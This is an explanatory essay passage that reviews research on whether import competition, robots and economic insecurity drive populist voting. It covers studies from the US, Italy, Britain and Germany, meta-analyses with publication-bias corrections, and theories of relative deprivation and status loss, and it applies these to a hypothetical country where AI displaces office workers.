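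They then compare how voting changed after 2000 in more and less exposed counties. Between 2002 and 2008, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure moved 2.2 points further towards the Democrats in House elections than one at the 25th. The effect was about 1.5 points in Senate elections, and exposure had no effect on presidential votes or turnout. Exposure was not linked to the Democratic share between 1992 and 2000, so these counties were probably not already moving towards the Democrats. The Democratic advantage peaked in 2008 and had disappeared by 2016.

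Much of the conflict between Che and colleagues and Autor and colleagues comes from the years their studies cover. About two-thirds of the steep fall in manufacturing employment between 2000 and the Great Recession came between the elections of November 2000 and November 2002. Autor and colleagues start their analysis of Congress in 2002, so their baseline would already include any early move towards the Democrats. When Che and colleagues apply both measures of exposure to the same years and areas, the results are similar.

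To explain why Democrats gained, they compare votes on trade bills by members of Congress who had narrowly won their seats. Democrats and Republicans who win narrowly represent similar places, so differences in how they vote probably come from their party. In the early 2000s, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to vote for restricting trade. From 2012 to 2016, Republicans were at least as hostile to trade as Democrats. Voters in exposed areas may have followed whichever party offered more protection from imports. Pro-trade Democrats also had reason to worry, and one of them, the Ohio congressman Tom Sawyer, lost his party's primary in 2002.

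This explanation does not fit the 2008 presidential election. Autor and colleagues found that exposed counties moved towards the Republican candidate, John McCain, who was a committed free trader.

The 2.2-point estimate also depends on the method. It falls to 1.2 points when Che and colleagues don't control for the share of manufacturing jobs, and it disappears when they drop all the controls for county characteristics. It rises to 7 points when they compare congressional districts instead of counties. The early Democratic gain is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

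Politicians can also prevent a swing in votes by changing their positions. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, the Stanford political economist who forecasts a backlash against AI, found that members of Congress from districts exposed to import competition became more likely to vote for protectionist bills, whichever party they belonged to. The shift was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones. Up to 2008, sitting members in the exposed districts did not lose votes. A shock can therefore change policy without changing who holds office, and a study of election results alone would miss this.

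### Why Italy's new populist party did not gain

Italy is a useful test because its voters had several populist parties to choose from, and the options changed between elections. *Globalization, robotization and electoral outcomes* (Caselli, Fracasso and Traverso, 2020) compares 684 local labour markets in the elections of 2001, 2008 and 2013. It considers Chinese imports, robots and immigration together, whereas most studies consider only one.

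Between 2001 and 2008, far-right parties did better in areas where robot use, import competition or immigration had risen more. The earlier paper *Globalization and Electoral Outcomes* (Caselli, Fracasso and Traverso) found the same for imports and immigration from 1994 to 2008. These gains were relative to other areas. The far-right share fell by 5.7 points in the average area between 2001 and 2008, so part of the shocks' effect was to slow a decline.

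By 2013, the Five Star Movement had about a quarter of the vote. The comedian Beppe Grillo had helped found it in 2009 as a revolt against the whole political class, and it did not fit neatly on the left or the right. It gained more where immigration had risen more, at the expense of the far right. Neither the movement nor the far right did better where Chinese imports had risen more. Of the three shocks, only robots were still associated with far-right gains.

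Caselli and colleagues think the far-right parties' troubles are part of the reason. Scandals had damaged the Northern League, the largest of them, and another had merged with a more moderate party. Some voters who were unhappy about immigration probably moved to Five Star because their usual party had lost credibility. Most studies of economic shocks do not account for chance events like these.

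Imports may have stopped mattering for a simpler reason. In the average area, Chinese imports per worker roughly quadrupled between 2001 and 2008, then fell by about a fifth by 2013. Voters had less new competition to react to, and some Italian industries had begun to benefit from China's growth.

The 2018 election helps to separate these explanations. By then the League had recovered and was promising protection against Chinese imports. *Italy just voted for two very different kinds of populism* (2018), an analysis on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports that regions whose jobs had suffered more from Chinese imports and automation voted more for the League. Neither shock helped Five Star, which was still strong enough to lead the next government. A populist party can evidently do well without attracting the places that lost most from trade, and those places may prefer a party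 that promises to deal with the cause.

### Brexit, Germany and the rest of western Europe

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig extended this kind of comparison to fifteen western European countries from 1988 to 2007. They measured each region's import shock using its earlier mix of industries, with Chinese exports to the United States as an instrumental variable. Regions with larger shocks moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties, and their electorates as a whole moved to the right. In Park's re-analysis, the link to nationalist voting was no longer statistically significant, which is a reason to give the finding less weight than the number of countries might suggest.

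Their 2018 article *Global Competition and Brexit* uses a similar design for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Support for leaving was higher in the British regions that Chinese imports had hit harder. Survey data suggest that people reacted more to the state of their region than to their own situation, so someone with a secure job in a declining area was also more likely to vote Leave. The number of immigrants in a region did not predict its vote, though arrivals from the newer EU member states did.

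If that is right, counting only the people who lose their jobs will understate the political effect. The German evidence suggested something similar for the 1930s, when shopkeepers and farmers moved further to the right than the unemployed. In the British case, though, people may have reacted without losing any income themselves.

Germany's recent experience is different because the country also gained a great deal from trade. After the fall of communism, its factories faced new competitors in eastern Europe and later in China, but both also became large customers. Christian Dippel, Robert Gold, Stephan Heblich and Rodrigo Pinto found that in German elections from 1987 to 2009, imports from these countries raised support for far-right parties and exports to them lowered it. The reaction was strongest among low-skilled manufacturing workers. Che and colleagues note that an earlier version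 of this research found no effect on turnout.

The far-right parties of that period were too small to win seats in the federal parliament, so the shift had little effect on who governed. It mattered more after 2013, when the new Alternative for Germany did better in places that had lost more from trade. As with the Tea Party, the discontent seems to have existed for some years before a party could use it.

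These studies all compare regions, but Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, study national electorates in 23 rich democracies between 1980 and 2019. They count the statements for and against trade and international cooperation in each party's manifesto, then weight the parties by their votes. Until the early 1990s, electorates moved on average towards parties that favoured openness, and from the mid-1990s onwards they moved away from them.

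Because the turn against openness began several years before China joined the WTO, the China shock cannot have started it, though it may have strengthened it. Australia and New Zealand moved the other way, probably because they sold China large amounts of raw materials, which fits the German result on exports. Even after decades of backlash, the average voter still supported parties that on balance favoured openness.

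Colantone and colleagues conclude that import competition helps explain the rise of the radical right but not that of the radical left. In Europe, the radical left gained more from austerity after 2008. Like Rodrik, they think economic and cultural causes work together.

### How researchers measure exposure to robots

Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are, but they are harder to study because no public register shows which factories have them. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports how many robots each country's industries use, and researchers divide these national totals among areas according to local employment, as they do for imports. A town with many car-making jobs therefore gets a high score even if its plant has never used a robot.

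The federation counts only reprogrammable machines that can move along at least three axes, so its data exclude office software. Industrial robots were also fairly rare in 2015, when Italy had about 3 per thousand workers and France and Spain had fewer than 2.

Companies tend to buy robots when business is good, so regions with many robots may be doing well for other reasons. To correct for this, researchers use an instrument like the one for imports, based on the robots that the same industries installed in other rich countries.

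Caselli and colleagues tested this instrument and found it less convincing than the one for Chinese imports. The trade data cover hundreds of separate products, but the robot data cover only a few broad industries, so the peculiarities of each industry are unlikely to cancel out. Car-making uses far more robots than most other industries, so a study may largely be comparing car towns with everywhere else. If car towns were moving to the right because of plant closures or a weakening union, researchers could mistake this for an effect of robots.

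### Robots and the radical right

*Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, compares American commuting zones in the 2016 election. Support for Trump was higher in zones with more exposure to robots, even after allowing for exposure to imports and offshoring. It also estimates that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

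Autor and colleagues found that a smaller trade shock would have given Clinton the same three states. Both claims can be true, because in an election that close, removing any one of several influences would change the result. But the two effects shouldn't be added together as if they were separate shares of Trump's victory. They may also overlap, since both measures of exposure use nearly the same industry shares.

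Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) avoid part of this problem by studying individuals instead of regions. Their article *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* uses surveys conducted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

The obvious approach would be to ask people what job they have and look up how easy it is to automate. But automation may already have changed their job. A man who lost his place on an assembly line and now works as a security guard would count as safe. Anelli and co-authors instead estimate which jobs a person would probably have had in the labour market as it was before the robots arrived, given their age, sex, education and region. The measure is roughly:

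**vulnerability = (the sum, over all occupations, of the chance of having had that job × how easily robots can do it) × the pace of robot adoption in the country**

Suppose a 45-year-old man without a degree would have had a 50 per cent chance of being a machine operator, a job that scores 0.8 for ease of automation, and a 50 per cent chance of being a driver, which scores 0.2. His average score, weighted by those chances, is 0.5. A graduate of the same age whose likely jobs all score 0.1 has an average of 0.1. If both live in a country that is installing robots quickly, the first man's vulnerability rises five times as fast as the graduate's.

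People more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration, their cultural conservatism and their exposure to trade. This design is better suited to showing who reacts than studies of regional votes, because it does not infer individual votes from regional totals. But the vulnerability measure combines age, sex, education and region, all of which affect voting in other ways. If robots spread fastest in the years when less educated men were moving to the right for cultural reasons, some of that movement would look like an effect of robots.

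Im and co-authors, in a study cited by Caselli and colleagues, also found more support for the radical right among survey respondents at risk from automation in eleven western European countries. Robots seem to have affected votes much as imports did, although few radical-right parties talked about robots. A later section covers whether their voters were blaming the wrong cause.

The effects of robots may still be less visible than those of imports. Autor and colleagues point out that new technology, unlike Chinese competition, has also changed work in rich cities full of professionals, so its effects are more spread out and harder to trace to one event. By this argument, gradual automation should provoke a weaker reaction than the China shock for the same number of lost jobs. The imagined country would be an exception if it lost jobs quickly enough, and the losses were concentrated enough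 in a few cities, for people to see them as a single event.

### Low-skill and high-skill imports

Most of the workers in these studies had little education, and competition that graduates face may have different effects. *Populism and the Skill-Content of Globalization* (Docquier, Iandolo and colleagues, 2025) separates imports and immigration by skill. Low-skill imports are goods whose production relies heavily on less educated workers, such as clothing, while high-skill imports depend more on educated workers.

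Their data cover 657 national elections in 55 countries from 1960 to 2019. They score each party's manifesto on two features of populism. One is hostility to the political establishment, and the other is a promise to protect people from threats such as foreign competition. They then combine the scores in two ways:

- **The volume of populism** is the share of votes that goes to parties above a certain score.
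- **The mean level of populism** is the average score of all parties, weighted by their votes.

Suppose three parties have scores of 2, 0.5 and 0, and win 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the vote respectively. If only the first party counts as populist, the volume is 20 per cent and the mean is 0.55. If the second party then copies some of the first party's rhetoric and its score rises to 1, the volume stays at 20 per cent but the mean rises to 0.70. The mean therefore includes changes in mainstream parties that the volume misses.

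Docquier and colleagues found that low-skill imports raised the vote for right-wing populists and the mean level of populism. Low-skill immigration moved votes from left-wing to right-wing populists. High-skill imports and high-skill immigration tended to reduce the populist vote. To separate cause from correlation, they used only the part of trade and migration that resulted from conditions in the countries the goods and migrants came from.

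One weakness of the populism score is that it includes opposition to trade. If a mainstream party responds to rising imports by proposing tariffs, its score rises even if it hasn't become more populist in any other way. Part of the effect of low-skill imports may therefore be greater demand for trade protection, which voters can support without turning against the political establishment.

The result for high-skill imports may not mean that graduates react more calmly to competition than factory workers do. Rich countries usually sell high-skill goods as well as buying them, so these imports often arrive alongside new export orders, and foreign software or machinery can make a country's own graduates more productive. Neither benefit helps an accountant whose work AI has taken over completely.

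## How much of the populist vote job loss explains

A shift of one or two percentage points in the vote can change who governs, but most successful populist parties win a far larger share than that. Economic losses of all kinds probably account for a modest part of the total populist vote and a larger part of its recent growth. The best-known estimate, about a third of the growth, is probably too high and covers much more than job loss.

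### A third of the rise, an eighth of the vote

Suppose a populist party rises from 10 to 16 per cent of the vote, and economic loss explains a third of the rise. That is two points, or an eighth of the party's vote. In Margalit's terms, economic loss has low explanatory significance, but it could still have high outcome significance if the election was won by only one point.

That depends on where the two points came from. Suppose the party belongs to a right-wing bloc that beat the left by 50.5 per cent to 49.5.

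| Without the economic loss, these voters would have | Right | Left | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen another party on the right | 50.5 | 49.5 | Right, by 1 point |
| Stayed at home | 49.5 | 50.5 | Left, by 1 point |
| Chosen a party on the left | 48.5 | 51.5 | Left, by 3 points |

Margalit thinks the first row describes many countries with proportional representation, where populist parties mostly take votes from other parties in the same bloc. In a two-way vote such as the Brexit referendum, each voter who changes sides shifts the margin by two votes. Chinese imports may have added about 4 points to the Leave vote, which was enough to decide the result but was only a thirteenth of Leave's 52 per cent.

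The share of the vote that economic loss explains also depends on the starting year. If the imaginary party had risen from nothing, a third of its rise would be a third of its vote. Across 30 European democracies, the populist share grew from under 7 per cent in the late 1980s to more than 27 per cent in the late 2010s. A third of that rise would be nearly 7 points, or a quarter of the late-2010s vote. Measuring from an earlier year can therefore double the share that economic loss explains, though nobody has shown that the one-third figure holds for the whole period.

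### Counting insecure voters

Margalit has since tried another approach, counting how many populist voters are economically insecure. *Countering right-wing populism*, Margalit's May 2025 essay for Equitable Growth, does this for ten European countries using four measures of insecurity, including low income, self-reported hardship, and being either unemployed or a manufacturing worker. Typically between 15 and 35 per cent of right-wing populist voters counted as insecure. If only a fifth of a party's voters are insecure, Margalit argues, insecurity can explain at most a fifth of its support.

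The real share should be lower still, because some insecure people would have voted for populists anyway. Guiso, Herrera and colleagues (2024) found in *Economic insecurity and the demand for populism in Europe* that about 30 per cent of populist voters were insecure, compared with just over 20 per cent of other voters. If 15 per cent of all voters choose populists, these figures imply that about 20 per cent of insecure voters do, compared with about 13.5 per cent of the rest. If insecure voters had voted like the rest, the populist share would have been about 13.5 per cent instead of 15. On this rough calculation, which is not in the article, insecurity explains about a tenth of the populist vote.

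But Margalit's upper limit holds only if people respond solely to their own finances. In the Brexit referendum, people with secure jobs in declining regions were also more likely to vote Leave, and an estimate that counts only economically insecure voters leaves them out.

Cultural explanations also leave out most populist voters under the same test, though they do better than economic insecurity. Margalit found that the two best cultural profiles were native-born people who feel immigration is eroding their culture, and rural people who feel ignored by urban elites. In France, Poland, the Netherlands and Germany, 30 to 40 per cent of populist voters fitted these profiles, against 10 to 25 per cent of other voters. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025) describes the populist base as a mixed coalition that differs from country to country, which seems right.

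### What 36 studies found

The broadest evidence on economic causes comes from a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Gábor Scheiring and co-authors. They searched three academic databases in 2022 and screened 788 records, of which 17 qualified. They found another 19 through the reference lists of those 17, recent reviews and a further search.

Scheiring and co-authors included only studies that presented original research on populist voting or attitudes and used a design that separates cause from correlation, such as an instrumental variable or an experiment. They defined economic insecurity broadly to include imports, robots, unemployment, austerity, bank failures, housing shocks and foreign-currency debts. Most of the studies cover western Europe or North America.

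All 36 studies report that insecurity increased populism. Of their 144 main estimates, 96 are significantly positive, 7 are significantly negative and 41 are not significant. If insecurity had no effect and researchers published everything, chance would produce only a few significant positive results. The significantly negative estimates come from particular groups. In Brazil, for instance, job insecurity made men more likely to vote for Jair Bolsonaro and women less likely.

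The results are weaker for the shocks closest to job loss. *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a critical essay on a statistics blog, lists the counts for the two largest groups separately. The last row shows the totals minus those counts.

| Cause studied | Estimates | Significantly positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import exposure | 47 | 28 | 60% |
| Labour-market uncertainty | 42 | 24 | 57% |
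| Everything else | 55 | 44 | 80% |

Results for automation were also more mixed than average. Austerity and subjective hardship, people's own sense that they are struggling, had the most consistent effects. Housing shocks also seemed to have a strong effect, but there were only two estimates. Such counts are crude because they ignore the size of each effect, and small studies can easily miss real effects. Still, Scheiring and co-authors found that austerity and subjective hardship remained ahead of imports after accounting for publication bias and differences in study design.

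The blog's author doubts that the results for subjective hardship support the usual story that factory closures drive populist voting. People often believe the country is in recession when it is growing, and they tend to vote on their view of the national economy more than on their own finances. Margalit would add that anger about cultural change can make people gloomier about the economy. An experiment by Rhodes-Purdy and co-authors, one of the 36 studies, found an effect in the other direction, in which economic decline made people angry, the anger fed cultural discontent, and the discontent increased populism. Both effects could be happening at once, so the strong results for subjective hardship don't show much about the effect of actual job loss.

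### Where the one-third figure comes from

Scheiring and co-authors report that economic insecurity explains around a third of recent surges in populism. Several separate studies arrived at this figure, though they did not all measure the same thing. It does not come from pooling the 144 estimates.

One of them, Dehdari's *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties*, examines layoff notices in Sweden. Bekhtiar (2025) has since reached a similar figure for the decline of manufacturing in Austria.

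| Place | Shock | What the "third" is |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1988–2007 | Chinese imports | 1.7 points for a shock one standard deviation larger, set against an average radical-right vote of 5% |
| Sweden, to 2010 | Layoff notices to low-skilled workers | 31% of the rise in the Sweden Democrats' vote |
| Hungary, 2006–2010 | Foreign-currency debt | 35% of the rise in the far-right vote |
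| Austria, 1995–2019 | Decline of manufacturing | About a third of the rise in the far-right vote |

The first row compares the effect of a larger shock with the size of the average radical-right vote, so it does not measure a share of any rise. Park's re-analysis also casts doubt on the underlying result. Scheiring has also written that Chinese imports explained around a third of the Leave vote. That would be about 17 points, while Margalit uses an estimate of 4 points.

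The other three rows measure part of a rise, but the Hungarian shock was unrelated to jobs. In Austria, trade and automation contributed about equally, so each explains roughly a sixth of the rise. Shares from different studies probably overlap, like the trade and robot estimates for the 2016 election, so it would be a mistake to add up a third for imports, a third for robots and a third for austerity.

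Dehdari's result is easier to apply to a new case because it is given in votes per layoff. Each layoff notice to a low-skilled, native-born worker added between 0.17 and 0.45 votes for the Sweden Democrats. If the 1.5 million displaced workers in the imagined country had the same effect, they would add between 255,000 and 675,000 radical-right votes, or 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points in an election with 35 million voters. But most of those workers are office staff, many of them graduates, and we have no good reason to expect them to react like low-skilled Swedes.

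### Publication bias

It is unusual for 36 studies to agree, and one possible reason is publication bias. Journals prefer significant results, so researchers may not submit insignificant ones, or may adjust their methods until they get a significant result. Scheiring and co-authors also looked for unpublished papers, but those reported positive effects too.

They ran two kinds of test. The first is for an unusual number of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. One version showed no clear jump at the threshold, but another, which counted results in narrow bands on either side, showed too many results just above it.

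The second test compares precise and imprecise studies. Without publication bias, imprecise studies should miss the true effect in both directions. If the disappointing ones go unpublished, the remaining imprecise studies will show effects that are too large. To compare studies with different outcomes, Scheiring and co-authors converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

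**partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + number of observations − 1)**

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. They then fitted a line through all the results:

**partial correlation = a + b × its standard error**

If b is above zero, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests bias. The constant a is the result that a perfectly precise study should find. The simple average of the partial correlations was 0.058, but a was only 0.016, though still significantly above zero.

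That is a fall of more than 70 per cent, and cutting the one-third figure by the same proportion would leave about 9 per cent. Even the critical blog essay warns against this calculation, because a partial correlation does not measure votes. Suppose two studies each find that a shock moved the vote by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. One covers 400 regions and the other 40,000 survey respondents. Their partial correlations are 0.10 and 0.01, although both found the same change in votes.

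The example also suggests that the correction may be too large. The study with fewer observations has both the larger partial correlation and the larger standard error, so the pair looks biased even if both teams were honest. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) describes a related problem in education research, where standardising the results can create a link between effects and their precision.

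There are good reasons to expect some bias, though. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) surveyed more than 68,000 meta-analyses and found that economics had the most severe selection bias of the four fields it covered. Correcting for that bias lowered the median probability that an effect existed in economics from 99.9 to 29.7 per cent. Research on local unemployment shows signs of it too. *Contextual-level unemployment and support for radical-right parties* combined 162 estimates from 49 studies and found a small positive effect, mostly in studies that set out a theory predicting one.

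Economic insecurity therefore probably accounts for less than a third of the rise, but nobody knows how much less. No newer pooled estimate of the causal studies seems to have settled this.

### Long-standing supporters and new ones

Earlier reviews were more sceptical, according to Scheiring and co-authors, because they relied heavily on surveys that compare populist voters with other people at a single moment. These surveys are good at describing a party's long-standing supporters, whose values change slowly. Most causal studies follow changes between elections, so they pick up the people who have just switched. Rodrik similarly distinguished the level of the populist vote from changes in it.

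This reply is fair, but it concedes much of Margalit's point, which was about total support. The remaining disagreement is whether economic loss also helped create the older supporters' cultural attitudes.

Many studies put economic and cultural variables into the same regression to see which predicts votes better. Suppose a factory closure makes a worker more hostile to immigration, and that hostility leads to a vote for the radical right. A regression that compares only workers with equal hostility would find that the closure had no effect, even though it led to the vote. *Why Controlling for Culture Can Hide Economic Causes of the Globalization Backlash* warns that such regressions cannot reliably separate economic effects from cultural ones. They can also understate the effect of culture if cultural discontent makes people feel poorer. Six of the 36 studies found that economic shocks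 affected votes partly through cultural attitudes.

Publication bias also affects research on immigration. *Local Immigration and Support for Anti-Immigration Parties* combined 20 causal studies and found that, after adjusting for this bias, local immigration had a negligible effect on far-right voting on average, though the effect varied widely between places. Culture could still be a cause, since people may worry about immigration to the country without having seen any in their own town. But doubts about the economic studies are no reason to assume that the cultural evidence is sounder.

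### People who stop voting

Most of these studies look at which party people chose, but people can also stop voting. Guiso and colleagues used European Social Survey interviews with more than 140,000 people from 2002 to 2018. They scored each person's insecurity based on recent unemployment, trouble living on their income, and manual work in manufacturing. Turnout was above 84 per cent among the least insecure third of people and just over 70 per cent among the most insecure third. Fewer than 10 per cent of the least insecure third voted populist, compared with more than 15 per cent of the most insecure third.

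Guiso and colleagues modelled voting as two decisions, whether to vote and then whom to vote for. They separated the two using election-day weather, assuming that rain keeps some people at home but does not change which party they prefer. A one-standard-deviation increase in insecurity lowered turnout by 6.3 per cent of its average and raised populist voting by 17 per cent of its average. In a version of the model that also allowed for trust in parties and views on immigration, 38 per cent of the rise in populist voting came through lower turnout.

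Lower turnout raises populists' share of the vote because it mostly removes votes from other parties. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people vote and 120 of them choose a populist party, giving it 15 per cent. After a shock, the populists gain 11 votes and the other parties lose 56, so the populists have 131 of 755 votes, or 17.4 per cent. If turnout had stayed at 800, those 131 votes would have been only 16.4 per cent.

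This result weakens a figure that Margalit's 2025 essay relies on. The figure comes from a 2017 study, apparently an early draft of the same research, in which a one-standard-deviation rise in insecurity added only 0.3 points to the populist vote. Insecurity accounted for about 7.4 per cent of that vote when indirect effects were included. In the published version, the same rise in insecurity adds roughly 2.6 points. However, using the weather corrects only for who turns out. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that insecure people may differ from secure ones in other ways that affect their choice of party.

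In the House elections that Autor and colleagues studied, turnout rose more in the places most exposed to Chinese imports. People who lose their jobs may stop voting while their neighbours become more likely to vote. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace* cites research by Thomas Kurer that fits this explanation. The threat of automation may push people towards populists, but those who lose their jobs are more likely to abstain.

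In the imagined country, most of the displaced are office workers, who usually vote at high rates, so their turnout has more room to fall. Guiso and colleagues estimate that going from no insecurity to the maximum lowers a person's chance of voting by 24 percentage points. If that happened to all 1.5 million displaced workers, there would be 360,000 fewer votes, about 1 per cent of the total. The real number would probably be lower, because factory work is part of the insecurity scale and few office workers would reach the maximum. Moderate parties in the large cities would lose most of those votes, so the populist share would rise a little even if nobody switched parties.

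## Relative deprivation and loss of status

In several earlier cases, the reaction spread well beyond people who had lost their jobs. German shopkeepers moved further to the right than the unemployed did, and in declining British regions people with secure jobs were also more likely to vote Leave. One explanation is that people care less about how much they have than about whether it is less than they think they are entitled to, compared with what others have, what they used to have or what they expected. This perceived shortfall is called relative deprivation.

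In the imagined country, output grows throughout, but 1.5 million people lose their jobs. If people react only to lost income, the anger should stay mostly among those 1.5 million, but if they react to lost standing, it could spread to many people whose pay has not changed. People who feel unfairly deprived tend to be angrier about politics, but the link is modest, and no study has cleanly separated the effect of lost standing from that of lost income.

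### From soldiers' promotions to revolutions

The idea of relative deprivation comes from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that men in the Army Air Corps were more frustrated about promotion than the military police, although the Air Corps promoted people much faster. Stouffer's explanation was that soldiers compared themselves with the men around them. An airman waiting for promotion knew plenty of similar men who had already been promoted, while a military policeman knew few. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues point out in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* that Stouffer's team never measured feelings of relative deprivation, but inferred them afterwards.

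In 1966 the British sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished personal from group deprivation. An accountant who loses her job might think she has done badly compared with other accountants. That should lead to individual responses, such as retraining or, in worse cases, drinking. Or she might think that accountants as a group have lost out while shareholders got rich, which gives her a reason to join a protest. Voth doubts whether lawyers, designers and journalists have enough in common to organise, and this is partly a doubt about whether they would ever feel deprived as a group.

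In 1962, the American political scientist James Davies applied the idea of relative deprivation to revolutions. He argued that they are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal, because people's expectations keep rising after their circumstances have stopped improving. This became known as the J-curve, because actual conditions plotted on a graph look like an upside-down J. Davies's examples included Russia in 1917 and Egypt in 1952. However, in hindsight it is easy to find such a curve before a revolution. The same pattern can also occur without one, as in the United States, where the boom of the 1920s gave way to a severe depression and voters elected Roosevelt.

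### Two workers with the same pay cut

Ted Gurr turned these ideas into a general theory in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). In rough form:

**relative deprivation = what people think they are entitled to − what they think they can get and keep**

Suppose an accountant and a typesetter each earn £40,000 until new software cuts their wages to £32,000. The accountant is young and had been counting on promotion. The typesetter has watched his trade shrink for years. Neither thinks they can earn more elsewhere.

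| | Accountant | Typesetter |
|---|---|---|
| Old pay | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| New pay | £32,000 | £32,000 |
| Pay each feels entitled to | £50,000 | £34,000 |
| Gap | £18,000 | £2,000 |

The typesetter and the accountant have lost the same amount, but the typesetter's gap is £2,000 and the accountant's is £18,000. If the accountant thought she could earn £46,000 at another firm, her gap would shrink to £4,000, so in Gurr's theory the option of leaving can reduce deprivation. A colleague might keep her £40,000 salary but learn that the firm has abolished the promotion she was counting on. Her gap would be £10,000, five times the typesetter's, even though her pay had not fallen.

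If Gurr is right, a count of displaced workers would miss many of the people AI makes angry. Office workers early in their careers, including the unemployed graduates discussed later, may have the most reason to be disappointed.

The formula may also explain why Marienthal was so quiet. Its resigned families had stopped expecting anything, which can also close the gap. The researchers there did not measure entitlement, so this reading is only plausible. It implies that anger might peak early in a shock and fade as people lower their expectations, even if their incomes never recover.

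### Grievance without organisation

The sociologist Charles Tilly and other critics objected that grievances are much more common than rebellions, so grievances cannot explain when rebellions happen. In their view, known as resource mobilisation, people act together when they have organisations, money, leaders and allies, and when the authorities look weak or divided. David Snyder and Tilly tested the two views on French records from 1830 to 1960. Hardship, measured by indicators such as food prices and industrial output, predicted the amount of collective violence poorly. Government repression and struggles over national power predicted it better.

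This is a strong objection to any forecast that assumes misery alone leads to revolt. It is weaker when a grievance changes suddenly and affects some places more than others. In 1830, English parishes with threshing machines had more riots than parishes without them, and there is no sign that they were better organised beforehand. Organisation still mattered, since local organisers helped the riots spread. Grievance probably affects how many people are willing to join a movement, and organisation whether one exists for them to join.

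The objection and Voth's similar argument about office workers both apply more to unrest than to elections, though someone still has to found a populist party and run its campaign.

### What 210 studies found

Smith and colleagues found more than 860 studies of relative deprivation written up to January 2010 and kept 210, covering about 186,000 people. They included only studies in which researchers asked individuals directly how they compared with some standard. This ruled out Gurr's own tests, in which he inferred deprivation from national figures on trade, growth, living costs and bad economic news.

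In the excluded tests, figures for whole societies had an average correlation of 0.51 with outcomes like unrest, far higher than any correlation in the studies of individuals. But such figures have the same ecological inference problem as research on the Nazi vote.

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The averages below cover individual tests of all kinds of outcome, including protest, prejudice, crime and poor health.

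| Tests included | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Tests with none of the improvements below | 0.08 |
| All tests | 0.13 |
| Tests that asked about feelings or unfairness | 0.17 |
| The same, with comparison and outcome at the same level | 0.20 |
| The same, with well-constructed measures | 0.23 |

Runciman distinguished between people comparing their group with other groups and comparing themselves with other individuals. Group comparisons should predict group behaviour, such as protest, and personal comparisons should predict personal behaviour, such as theft. Many researchers mixed up the two, for example by asking whether people earned less than their neighbours and using the answer to predict political action.

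Feelings matter because people can notice a gap and think it is fair, as a nurse may when surgeons earn more. In the nine projects that specifically measured anger or resentment, which covered only about 2,000 people, the average correlation between deprivation and outcomes was 0.34. Deprivation therefore accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in outcomes in those projects, and for under 2 per cent across all tests.

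The results for collective action are less clear than the overall averages. Questions about feelings had a correlation of 0.14 with collective action, no better than the 0.15 for questions about the size of the gap. Tests that combined feelings with a comparison between groups reached 0.20. Group comparisons may well matter for protest, but the general finding about anger comes mostly from other outcomes, such as attitudes towards other groups and individual misbehaviour.

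Most of the studies asked people about their feelings and behaviour at the same time, so some people may have felt more cheated because they had gone on a march. Only 12 studies followed people over time, and only three were experiments. Smith and colleagues found no serious publication bias, but the average correlation was 0.11 in journal articles and about half that in dissertations and unpublished papers. This gap could be due to chance, though publication bias would also tend to produce a gap in this direction.

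### Keeping a job but losing standing

Political scientists have used a related idea, subjective social status, to study populist voting. Surveys measure it by asking people to place themselves on a ladder from the bottom of society to the top. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall reported in 2017 that, across 20 developed democracies, people who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, the relative status of men without a degree had fallen since 1987.

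Gidron and Hall argue that economic and cultural change can both lower a person's status. A man whose skilled factory job disappears may feel that his status has fallen, and may feel it more if society now gives graduates more respect. This fits Rodrik's view that economic and cultural causes work together. But the evidence is only correlational, and people who are unhappy with society for other reasons may also rate their own status lower.

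Thomas Kurer's 2020 study comes closer to separating loss of income from loss of status. Kurer followed the same people over many years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, concentrating on routine workers such as clerks and machine operators, whose occupations were shrinking. Some moved to better jobs, some fell into worse jobs or unemployment, and others stayed in routine work. The populist right appealed most to those who stayed. They had kept their wages but were falling behind as other occupations grew.

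That is good evidence that people can turn to populists without losing a job, but weaker evidence that loss of status is the reason. A clerk who has watched half the office leave may be worried about next year's income, which is an economic concern even though this year's pay has not changed. In the imagined country, where 95 per cent of jobs remain, workers who keep their jobs would far outnumber those who lose them, but it is not known how many would feel they had lost status.

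### Was the 2016 American vote about status?

Donald Trump won over members of dominant groups who felt their position slipping, as the political scientist Diana Mutz argued in a 2018 article, *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*. White Americans were hearing that they would soon be a minority, a Black president had just served two terms, and China was challenging America's place in the world. Unlike the occupational status Kurer studied, this kind of status belongs to a race, religion or nation.

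Mutz used a survey of just over 1,200 people, who were interviewed in October 2012 and again in October 2016. Comparing each person's answers over time removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as upbringing. People who had lost income, lost a job or felt worse off were no more likely than others to switch to Trump. People were more likely to switch if they had become more supportive of social hierarchy, or if they now found themselves further from the Democratic candidate or closer to the Republican one on trade and China.

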